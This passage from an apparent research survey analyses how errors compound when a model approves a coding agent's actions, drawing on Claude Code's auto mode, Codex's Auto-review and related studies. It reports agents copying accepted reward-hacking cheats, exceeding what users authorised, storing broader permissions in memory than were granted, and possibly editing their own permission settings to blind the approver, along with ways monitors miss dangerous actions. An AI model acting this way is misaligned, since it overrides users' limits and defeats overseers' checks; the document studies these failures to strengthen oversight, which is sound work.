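A method that scores entire sessions at once avoids the factor of T, but it needs a search that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can entirely remove the growth in error for one simple class of language model.

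Recoverability matters a good deal for misspecified learners. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small environments. In the first, the expert can undo a mistake in one step, but behaviour cloning can lose on the order of T²ε. In the second, undoing a mistake takes k steps, and behaviour cloning again loses T²ε, while DAgger loses about kTε. In the third, nobody can undo a mistake, and every method can lose T²ε.

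### Continuous actions

In the results so far, the learner picks actions from a list and can be exactly right. A steering angle is a real number, so a learned driver is nearly always slightly off. If any difference counts as an error, the driver's error rate is close to 100% and the bounds become useless. How well the driver does depends on whether these small differences grow as it drives.

Imitation errors can grow exponentially in an unstable system, such as a pencil balanced on its tip. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away quickly if nobody interferes. Their result covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy that is deterministic or adds the same random noise in every state. In the worst case, the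 policy's error when it acts exceeds the smallest achievable error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation of either expert. If the learner imitates closely, it destabilises one of the two systems, and its small errors then multiply at every step.

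In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that sending no control signal, or a random one, eventually did better than every learned policy. Both approaches produced larger errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate.

Two techniques already common in robotics avoid this worst case. They are *action chunking*, in which the learner commits to several actions at once, and the diffusion policy, which samples actions at random from a distribution that depends on the state. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and adding chunking improved the results further. Ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid the worst case if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. But if the system may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

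*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies the benefit of action chunking. Over T steps, a policy that chooses one action at a time from the current state can multiply its error by 2^T. With chunks of k actions, the factor is at most about (k+1)^(T/k), if the learner fits the expert well over the whole chunk. Over 20 steps, chunking lowers the factor from about a million to 3,125 for chunks of four and to 121 for chunks of ten. A policy that still makes every decision separately, but bases each one on an earlier state, gets exactly the same reduction, so the benefit can't come simply from making fewer decisions.

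Dividing the range of actions into bins makes them discrete but introduces rounding error. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), methods that use only recordings can't in general do better than T times the sum of the sampling error and the rounding error. More recordings reduce only the sampling error.

### Checking the conditions in practice

A developer can test whether the expert is deterministic by giving the same person the same cases twice, some time apart. If the answers differ, the linear guarantee for deterministic experts doesn't apply, and the developer has to decide whether the model should copy the variation or filter it out.

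The same test helps show whether the learner can represent the expert. As the model trains on more recordings, its disagreement with the person on fresh recordings should keep falling. If it levels off well above the person's disagreement with themselves, the model probably lacks some information or capacity that the person has, and more recordings of the same kind won't help.

Shared parameters are easy to confirm, because a single network that makes every decision has them. The bracket experiment is a reason to check further whether performance falls as sessions get longer, by training on the same number of sessions at each of several lengths.

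Recoverability is the hardest condition to verify. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu et al., 2023) points out that it often fails where some actions carry serious risks. Average results from ordinary sessions are weak evidence for it, because the worst state determines μ and may never appear in the recordings. Verifying it requires finding the most damaging single decision the learner could make and working out how much worse the outcome would be if the expert took over at the next step.

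## Does the quadratic bound apply to predicted approval?

The T²ε theorem holds for a model approver just as it does for a learned driver, as long as the agent it supervises stays the same. But it is of limited use to developers, because most of the approver's mistakes included in ε are wrong denials, which usually do little damage. How fast the harm grows depends on the much rarer wrong approvals, and on whether their effects end at once, persist, or make further wrong approvals more likely.

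### An approver as a policy with two actions

To apply the theorem, we treat the approver as the learner, the person as the expert, and everything else, including the agent, as the environment. As before, the state includes the log and the agent's current proposed action. The approver can allow or block that action. If it allows the action, the software runs it and adds the result to the log. If it blocks the action, the log gets a refusal instead. Either way, the agent then proposes its next action. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

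The theorem also requires the environment to respond in the same way whoever makes the decision, and an agent whose weights don't change meets this condition. It may change course after a refusal, but it learns of the refusal only through the log, which is part of the state. The theorem that Ross and colleagues state then gives

J(model approver) ≤ J(person) + T²ε,

with ε measured, as before, in sessions that the person supervised.

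OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a model approver in the coding agent Codex, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on changes who answers the agent's requests but not what the agent can reach, which is the kind of swap the theorem covers. However, two details can stop the theorem from applying. The reviewer returns a reason with its decision, and a person might give a different reason or none, so the agent could respond differently to the two refusals. The agent might also behave differently from the start if its instructions mention a model reviewer. Developers can avoid both problems by measuring ε in sessions where a person decides but the agent gets the same instructions and the same style of refusal as in normal use.

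### When the agent changes

Once developers retrain the agent, they have to measure ε again. The old value may be worthless, even if it was zero.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They study a mediator that learns from an expert mediator's records and recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. In one of their examples, the learned mediator matches the expert in every state that occurs while everyone follows the recommendations. Then one agent deviates and reaches a state that the records don't contain. The expert would have handled that state well, but the learner may not. Agents can therefore gain more by deviating from the learner's recommendations than from the expert's, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the game.

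An approver vetoes actions instead of recommending them, but it has the same weakness. If it agrees with the person about everything the old agent proposed, ε is zero and so is the bound. But if the new agent makes a kind of proposal the old one never made, the approver could be wrong about it at every step.

An approver trained on one agent can still work on another, though. Saunders and colleagues trained their Pong classifier on one program's moves, then used it to supervise several others, including one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe. The zone looked much the same whichever program was playing, whereas in Road Runner the program found a way to die that the classifier had not learned to recognise.

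### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. An approver reviews 1,000 actions in a session. On average, 1 in 1,000 is harmful, meaning that an attentive person would block it, and the person would allow all the others. Call this share p. The approver misses a share m = 17% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, which are the rates that Anthropic reported for its classifier on two test sets. Then

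ε = pm + (1 − p) × 0.004 = 0.00017 + 0.003996 ≈ 0.0042.

The bound stops being informative after 1/ε (about 240) reviewed actions. For the full session of 1,000 steps, it allows an extra cost of about 4,200, although the total cost can't exceed 1,000.

These 240 actions may cover a good deal of work, because T counts only the actions that reach the approver. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they need no approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. At that rate, 240 reviewed actions correspond to about 3,300 actions in all.

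Wrong denials make up about 96% of ε in the example. If mistakes were independent, the model would disagree with the person at least once in more than 98% of sessions, but it would approve something harmful in only 16%. The proof of the theorem treats both kinds of disagreement as the possible start of a disaster. For estimating harm, a more useful number is the chance that an action is harmful and the approver misses it:

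h = pm = 0.00017,

or about one in every 5,900 reviewed actions.

### Three ways for harm to grow

In the simplest case, each wrong approval causes harm once and has no further effect. For example, the agent might send a customer an email that the user would have stopped. The expected number of wrong approvals is hT, or 0.17 over 1,000 actions, so a session ten times as long has ten times as many on average.

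Other harms keep costing something until somebody repairs them. Anthropic lists several in its default rules for what the classifier should block, such as turning off logging or installing a key that gives lasting access to a machine. If such a harm costs 1 at every step from its approval to the end of the session, a wrong approval at step t costs T − t + 1. Adding this up over all the steps gives

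h × T(T + 1)/2 ≈ hT²/2 = 85.

This total grows with the square of the session length even if the approver never makes a second mistake. The square comes from how long the harm lasts. If somebody repaired each harm within k steps, the total would be at most hTk, which is linear in T, and k would play the role that recoverability plays in imitation learning.

In the third case, the first wrong approval makes later ones more likely, raising their rate from h to h′. The chance that the first one has happened before step t is roughly h(t − 1). Summed over the session, this gives about hT²/2 steps at the higher rate, so the expected number of wrong approvals is about

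hT + (h′ − h) × hT²/2.

If h′ is ten times h, this comes to 0.17 + 0.00153 × 85, or about 0.30. The tenfold increase in the rate less than doubles the total because most sessions of this length never contain a first wrong approval.

The formulas are good approximations when hT is small. The table uses exact sums and counts at most 1 per step, as the theorem requires, so two of its entries for 1,000 actions are slightly lower than the figures above.

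| Reviewed actions | Wrong approvals at a constant rate | Cost if each harm lasts to the end | Wrong approvals if the first raises the rate tenfold | The T²ε bound, or T if smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 80 | 0.29 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 5,200 | 9.6 | 10,000 |

Lasting harms produce by far the largest total of the three at every length. Feedback between mistakes hardly matters at 100 actions but multiplies the total by more than five at 10,000. In still longer sessions, the first wrong approval would nearly always come early, and the count would again grow in proportion to length, at ten times the original rate.

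The approver alone can't cause a tenfold increase in h. It already misses 17% of harmful actions, so if it missed all of them, h would rise only by a factor of 5.9, and the expected number of wrong approvals over 1,000 actions would be about 0.24. Any larger increase would require the agent to propose harmful actions more often.

### Can a gate that never acts make errors compound?

One might object that an approver can't compound its errors because it doesn't act. A learned driver's mistake steers the car somewhere new, but an approver's mistake only permits what the agent was about to do anyway. The approver also can't approve more harmful actions than the agent proposes, so if p stays fixed, even an approver that allows everything would let through an average of one harmful action per 1,000.

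This is generally correct, and it is an important difference from driving. The worst outcome is usually close to what the agent would do with no supervision. But a veto can also cause damage, for example if an agent stops a service to update it and the approver then refuses to let the agent restart it.

But the limit applies only to the number of wrong approvals, and a single wrong approval early in a session can do damage for hundreds of steps. The value of p can also change during a session. The approver never proposes anything, but it affects what it will have to judge later, because the agent's proposals depend on the state, which includes the results of every action the approver has allowed. In the repository example, the agent proposed deleting the build configuration only because the approver had let it delete the branches on the server.

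A narrower version of the objection holds up better. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study agents that can interfere with the feedback they learn from. They observe that if a person rates an action before it runs, the action can't have corrupted its own rating. Likewise, an action that would disable the approver must first get past a working approver. This protection lasts only one step. If an agent gets approval to edit its own permission settings, an action Anthropic also lists among those to block, it might be able to raise m to 100% for the rest of the session.

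### Denials, retries and tired reviewers

Wrong denials affect a session's length more than its safety. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue more than half the time. The worked example has about four wrong denials per session. If each led to one extra proposal, and those proposals were ten times as likely as usual to be harmful, they would add only about 0.007 to the expected 0.17 wrong approvals.

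A correct denial can be riskier, because the agent may try the same harmful action again. If the approver had an independent 17% chance of missing it each time, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. If the approver always missed the same 17% of actions and always caught the rest, repeated attempts would make no difference. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the risk falls between these two cases whenever some actions are harder to catch than others, so calculating it from the average miss rate overstates it. Claude Code and Codex both limit such attempts by stopping the agent after repeated denials, which in Claude Code means three in a row or twenty in a session.

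The human expert also changes during a session. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that copied these testers perfectly would have an ε of zero but would miss just as many dangerous commands late in a session. The worked example therefore defines harm by what an attentive person would block.

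### Earlier approvals as precedent

An approver usually receives a log of the session so far, and it can wrongly treat an earlier approval as permission to do something similar. A driving program has no equivalent problem, because one bad turn doesn't make later bad turns look acceptable. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In some cases a similar action had been allowed earlier, and Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern".

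Some systems let users set a precedent deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A careless session-wide approval covers every later action of that type in the session. A model approver that generalizes too broadly from one approval creates the same kind of rule without anyone asking for it.

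Tian and colleagues measured this effect in 13 open-weight models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. Each model worked through a list of ten requests, such as deleting files, and could carry out each request, skip it or ask the user. The seventh request was off limits, for instance because the file was under a legal hold. The third involved either an ordinary file or a look-alike whose legal hold had been lifted, so the model could properly delete it. The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, wrongly carried out the seventh request 5.5% of the time after an ordinary file and 52.9% of the time after a look-alike. The rate rose in all 13 models, though only by about one percentage point or less in the two least affected.

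To find the cause, Tian and colleagues changed the look-alike's recorded decision in the history from "delete" to "skip", and the models became more likely to skip the protected file as well. Writing each file's status next to its name removed at least 87% of the effect. One look-alike was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little, which resembles a single jump from h to h′ more than a steady increase.

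Here, however, a correct approval causes the jump. The person would have approved the look-alike too, so it also appears in sessions that a person supervised. Developers who test an approver on complete recorded sessions will therefore include this effect in ε, but those who test it on isolated actions will leave it out. Correct approvals are also far more common than wrong ones. Suppose a look-alike appears once every 100 actions, and after the first one the approver misses 51% of harmful actions instead of 17%. The expected number of wrong approvals over 1,000 actions is then about 0.48, compared with 0.20 if only a wrong approval could cause the same jump.

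Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured the influence of right and wrong precedents separately. They gave models 65 borderline requests, such as refunds and warranty repairs, along with the written policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. With no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 51.5% of the requests. Three wrongly approved cases raised this to 76.7%, and three wrongly denied cases lowered it to 6.4%. Correctly decided cases had smaller effects, and the model approved 40.0% of requests after correct approvals and 32.1% after correct denials.

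Each kind of mistake made further mistakes of the same kind more likely. Correct approvals made the model slightly stricter, whereas Tian and colleagues found the opposite. The likely reason is that the correctly approved cases in this study were plainly stronger than the request and made it look weak. In Tian and colleagues' study, the look-alike and the protected file had nearly the same markings.

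Neither study directly measures h′ for a deployed approver. Yao and colleagues used requests that were close calls, and decisions on these are easier to sway than a decision on a command to wipe a database. Larger models were also less susceptible. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the recorded decisions as DeepSeek did, but the researchers detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling DeepSeek to ignore past decisions and apply only the written criteria did not eliminate the effect of switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", but only reduced it from 39.0 percentage points to 29.1.

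### Precedent for the agent

The agent also reads the log, so an approval can raise p as well as m. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions. With an empty record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, but 86% did when the record contained one accepted cheat. Among GPT-5.6 Terra agents, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

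If an agent's harmful proposals responded as strongly, p would rise by a factor of between three and ten, and a tenfold increase in h would no longer seem implausible. But all of these problems offered an opportunity to cheat, which ordinary work does not. In most of the experiments, agents also saw a teammate's cheat. When the record attributed the cheat to a teammate, all 84 agents repeated it, compared with 72 of 84 when it attributed the same cheat to the agent's own earlier attempt.

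A harmful action stays in the log even when it is blocked. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A correct denial prevents the harm at that step but may still leave the agent with an idea it would not otherwise have had.

Some agents change only after several bad examples. *History Anchors* (2026) tested 17 leading models on scenarios in which the log showed earlier unsafe choices and the instructions included a sentence about staying consistent. With both present, every flagship model that had previously made no unsafe choices made them at least 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched after one unsafe entry in the log, and GPT-5.5 switched after three. An agent like GPT-5.5 would need three wrong approvals before its error rate rose. At h = 0.00017, that would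 almost never happen within 1,000 actions.

Simple mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total and inserted errors into their earlier answers. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models that reasoned before answering mostly avoided this problem. Reasoning seems to help less against precedents about what is allowed. In one of Yao and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek from 55 to 38 percentage points, and Tian and colleagues still found that precedents had an effect in all four models they tested with reasoning turned on.

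### When precedents outlast the session

Clearing the log at the end of a session should return h′ to h, unless the agent keeps notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for later use. In new sessions with high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without the notes and 66% to 81% of the time with them. Of 599 notes, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given.

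If precedents carry over completely, T in the third formula is the total across all linked sessions. With the numbers in the table, ten separate sessions of 1,000 actions would produce about 2.9 wrong approvals, but ten linked sessions would produce 9.6. How much carries over depends on what the notes contain. In Vaid's study, fresh agents given a new problem and only their predecessor's notes cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen a cheat accepted and 32% of the time if it had not.

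### Measuring the increase

Estimating h′ from natural mistakes would be slow. At one wrong approval per 5,900 reviewed actions, developers would need a very large number of sessions to see how often a second follows the first. They could instead plant the first mistake, using the paired design of Tian and colleagues. They would make two copies of a recorded session that differ at one early step, where one log shows that the approver allowed a harmful action and the other shows an ordinary action.

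Giving the approver the same harmful proposals later in both copies would show how much m changes. Letting the agent continue from both copies in a sandbox would show how much p changes. Multiplying the two new rates gives h′. If neither rate changed, that would rule out feedback between mistakes for that kind of action, and only lasting harms could still make the total cost grow with the square of the session length.

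## What deployed model approvers show about long sessions

Claude Code and Codex let a model approve actions in everyday use, and their makers have published error rates for these approvals. Anthropic also tested whether its classifier gets worse as a session goes on and found that it does not. But the classifier's mistakes never took effect in that test, so the evidence on whether one wrong approval leads to another comes mostly from other systems.

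### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of the program start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Claude Code allows many routine actions, such as reading and searching files, without sending them to the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, in the second stage, the model reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning before it decides.

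The second stage is meant to reduce wrong denials. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also increases wrong approvals. Anthropic collected 52 real *overeager* actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage missed 6.6% of these and the full system missed 17%, so about three-fifths of the misses came from the second stage, which is the one that reasons.

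A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee denied or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the commentary so that the agent can't win approval with claims such as that the user implicitly agreed to something earlier. It removes the output mainly because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted. As a result, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic put both kinds of text back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

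After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

### Codex's Auto-review

When a Codex agent requests an action that its sandbox forbids, such as network access, a second Codex agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI, this reviewer gets a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

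Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. They give no sample size for either figure. The approval rate measures convenience, since a reviewer that allowed everything would score 100%. In their illustrative snapshot of 720 reviewed actions, the reviewer denied seven and the agent found another way forward after four, so the user had to step in three times instead of 720.

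Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but this permits only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry. This limit is a sensible precaution against treating one approval as permission for similar actions later.

The stopping rules in both products count denials, so they work well when an agent keeps requesting actions that a strict approver denies. They work much less well when the approver has become lenient, because it denies fewer requests. In Codex, any approval, even a wrong one, also resets the count of consecutive denials. If wrong approvals made further wrong approvals more likely, Codex would become less likely to call a person as the errors accumulated.

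### People and the classifier over a session

The best evidence on session length comes from an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic planted a dangerous command among the permission requests shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while auto mode's stayed flat.

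The commands that auto mode missed were also hard for people to catch. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the overall block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The developer was studying its own product, and the testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, and approving the dangerous command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Programmers protecting their own databases would probably block more than 13.6% of such commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the fall may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

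The comparison with the classifier is harder to dismiss because the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large. But the comparison depends on which people the classifier replaces. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against using it in place of careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the planted commands, these actions ran, so the sessions include their consequences. But users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so part of the difference may come from the kind of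 work people did in each mode.

*Classifier context rot* found that leading models used as monitors missed dangerous actions two to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity. Auto mode's classifier should take longer to reach that length, because it gets no command output and so reads a much shorter record. Even so, a flat rate over fifty prompts is weak evidence about an agent that works overnight and may go through thousands.

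### When the request leaves the limits unstated

The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous, but many real mistakes are not. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves the limits of the job vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they made the tasks ambiguous on purpose.

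In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex missed 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed 28 of 35 (80%). The approvers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. Claude Code, for example, blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

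The main reason is that the approvers hadn't been given the rule. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't specify that they meant only their own. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in any output the agent had received. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the rule and had each product judge the same recorded actions again.

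| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Wrongly denied, original request | Wrongly denied, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer, which a change in strictness could not have achieved. But a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of the 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a more capable one. In imitation learning terms, these approvers are misspecified, so a better learner makes the same mistake.

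The experiment also shows when an approver benefits from reading command outputs. Yang and colleagues had nine models check the recorded actions using the same procedure. When the rule was unstated, adding outputs left the miss rate at around 60%. When the rule was stated, outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because they can supply information missing from the command. For example, a command that cancels job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. Showing outputs to the reviewer, as Codex does, therefore helps mainly when the user has been specific. Claude Code withholds them to protect against planted instructions, and so loses that benefit.

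The approvers' verdicts are partly random. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions and missed 13, then 10, then 16, so an agent that proposes a blocked action again may get a different answer. An approver can also repeat an error because a rule remains unstated throughout the session. If it doesn't know whose files the user meant, it may wrongly approve several deletions in a row, even if the first approval didn't cause the others. Clusters of wrong approvals in session logs are therefore poor evidence that one error causes another.

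### Evidence that one error leads to another

The most direct evidence from a deployed approver is Anthropic's review of actions its classifier wrongly approved, mostly because it misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite history that others rely on. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

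This shows how an earlier approval can lead to a later one, but not how often it does. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions, so the number of misses that involved an earlier approval must be small, and that earlier approval may have been correct. To show that it caused the miss, Anthropic would have to run the classifier on the same action with the earlier approval removed.

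For one kind of action, earlier approvals can no longer lead the classifier to approve a new request. Auto mode now has a category of "hard denies", which covers sending code or secrets to outside parties. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve anything in this category, even if the user consents.

In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) followed approved mistakes through three rounds of revision. A small language model answered 100 questions about short passages, and a model from Lightcap, a software system that checks answers before publication, approved or rejected each answer. A larger model then revised the answer, a medium-sized one revised the result, and the larger one revised it again. Each approved revision replaced the version before it. If the checker rejected a revision, the last approved version stood.

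Among the 65 questions whose first answer was approved, the share with a wrong approved answer was 18.5% at first, then 27.7%, 23.1% and 27.7% after successive revisions. The share rose, fell and rose again, whereas steadily compounding errors would have raised it at every revision. Over the three revisions, answers changed from right to wrong 20 times and from wrong to right 14 times, raising the number of wrong answers from 12 to 18. The increase could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.7 to 19.6 percentage points.

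Some of the mistakes were real. When asked to name an Italian sculptor, the first two models answered Bernini, the third changed this to Canova, and the checker approved the change. Others were trivial, because Alpay and Alpay counted any departure from the reference wording as an error. "4.7 yards per carry" counted as wrong when the reference was "4.7", and it remained until a later stage because the checker rejected its replacement. The checker was also very permissive. In a separate test, it approved 291 of 302 answers that people had marked as containing unsupported claims. Because it rejected so few bad answers, the results mostly reflect how well the models revised. They do show that an approved error needn't be permanent if later steps can overwrite it, which is possible for a draft answer but not for a deleted database.

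An approval can also change what the agent proposes next, as it did when Vaid showed coding agents a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid also tried to separate the effect of the approval from that of the example. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Withdrawing the wrong approval made the cheat less common, but most agents still used it because they had already learned that it worked.

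The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents still cheated if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, but only 20% did if it showed no verdict. These results are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and an automatic test gave the approvals. They are still a reason to worry that an agent's proposals may get worse during a long session, even if the approver stays just as good.

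The length of a session could also lower accuracy, apart from any earlier errors, and Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total experiment to separate the two causes. When they replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models that answered without reasoning were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell when a history of the same length contained wrong answers, so earlier errors affected these models much more than length did.

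Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. This remedy suits a running total, where the last correct sum contains everything the model needs, but it is less suitable for an approver, which may need a message from 200 steps earlier in which the user said to leave the server alone. Asking the model to recheck its earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking introduced new mistakes.

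Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled this pattern. They caution that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion. Wrongly approving an action also differs from getting a sum wrong. Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in the arithmetic task, but most of the overeager actions that auto mode missed got past its reasoning stage.

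### How strong the feedback is

The growth of errors over a long session depends a good deal on how long one mistake keeps affecting later steps. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, estimates this effect for agents that use software tools. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, using the tool calls that successful runs had in common as the standard path. After each call off this path, the chance that the next call would also be off it rose by 22.7 percentage points, to more than double the usual rate.

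That is strong feedback, but it can fade quickly. If only the immediately preceding call matters, the extra risk is 22.7 points one step later, about 5 points two steps later and about 1 point three steps later. Each departure would then produce about 0.29 further departures on average, so the total number of mistakes would be about 29% higher than without feedback and would still grow in proportion to the length of the session. Quadratic growth needs an influence that persists, such as a precedent that stays in the log and counts as much at step 500 as at step 50.

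Lee also found some sign of a slower process. Successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half and separated only afterwards. At the midpoint, a simple monitor restarted the third of runs that were furthest from the standard path. This raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points, so restarting removed at least some of what had accumulated.

Agents can also recover from mistakes without a restart, and a first mistake sometimes makes the second easier to handle. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents that had recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. These were errors in doing the task, where a failed command is a sign that something is wrong. A wrong approval usually gives no such sign, because the action succeeds.

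### Interpreting a flat block rate

Auto mode's flat block rate is good evidence that the classifier doesn't become careless through repetition, as people seem to. By the late prompts, the sessions contained dozens of ordinary approvals, but the classifier was no more willing to allow a clearly dangerous command. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that precedents mislead models, because their precedents closely resembled the forbidden action, while an ordinary build command doesn't resemble a destructive one.

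However, the human testers decided what ran in those sessions, so the block rate has the same limitation as an error rate measured on an expert's recordings. The planted command also never ran, so no session continued from a state that a wrong approval had damaged.

Risk can also grow over a session even if the block rate stays constant. If an approver catches 89% of dangerous commands and its misses are independent, it will let through at least one of ten such commands 69% of the time. If an approved mistake leads the agent to propose three times as many dangerous commands, three times as many will get through on average at the same block rate. The block rate also doesn't measure how long each harm lasts.

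Even a severe dependence on earlier errors could fail to show up in an average block rate. In the worked example above, an approver wrongly allows one in about 5,900 reviewed actions, so only about 0.85% of sessions contain a wrong approval within the first 50. If the approver then allowed everything in those sessions, the block rate across all sessions after 50 actions would fall from 89% to 88.2%. To detect that drop reliably, researchers would need roughly 27,000 planted commands early in sessions and another 27,000 late in them, about 50 times the number in Anthropic's study. They could avoid most of that work by also planting the first wrong approval in every test session.

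## Drift when the approver's judgments are used for training

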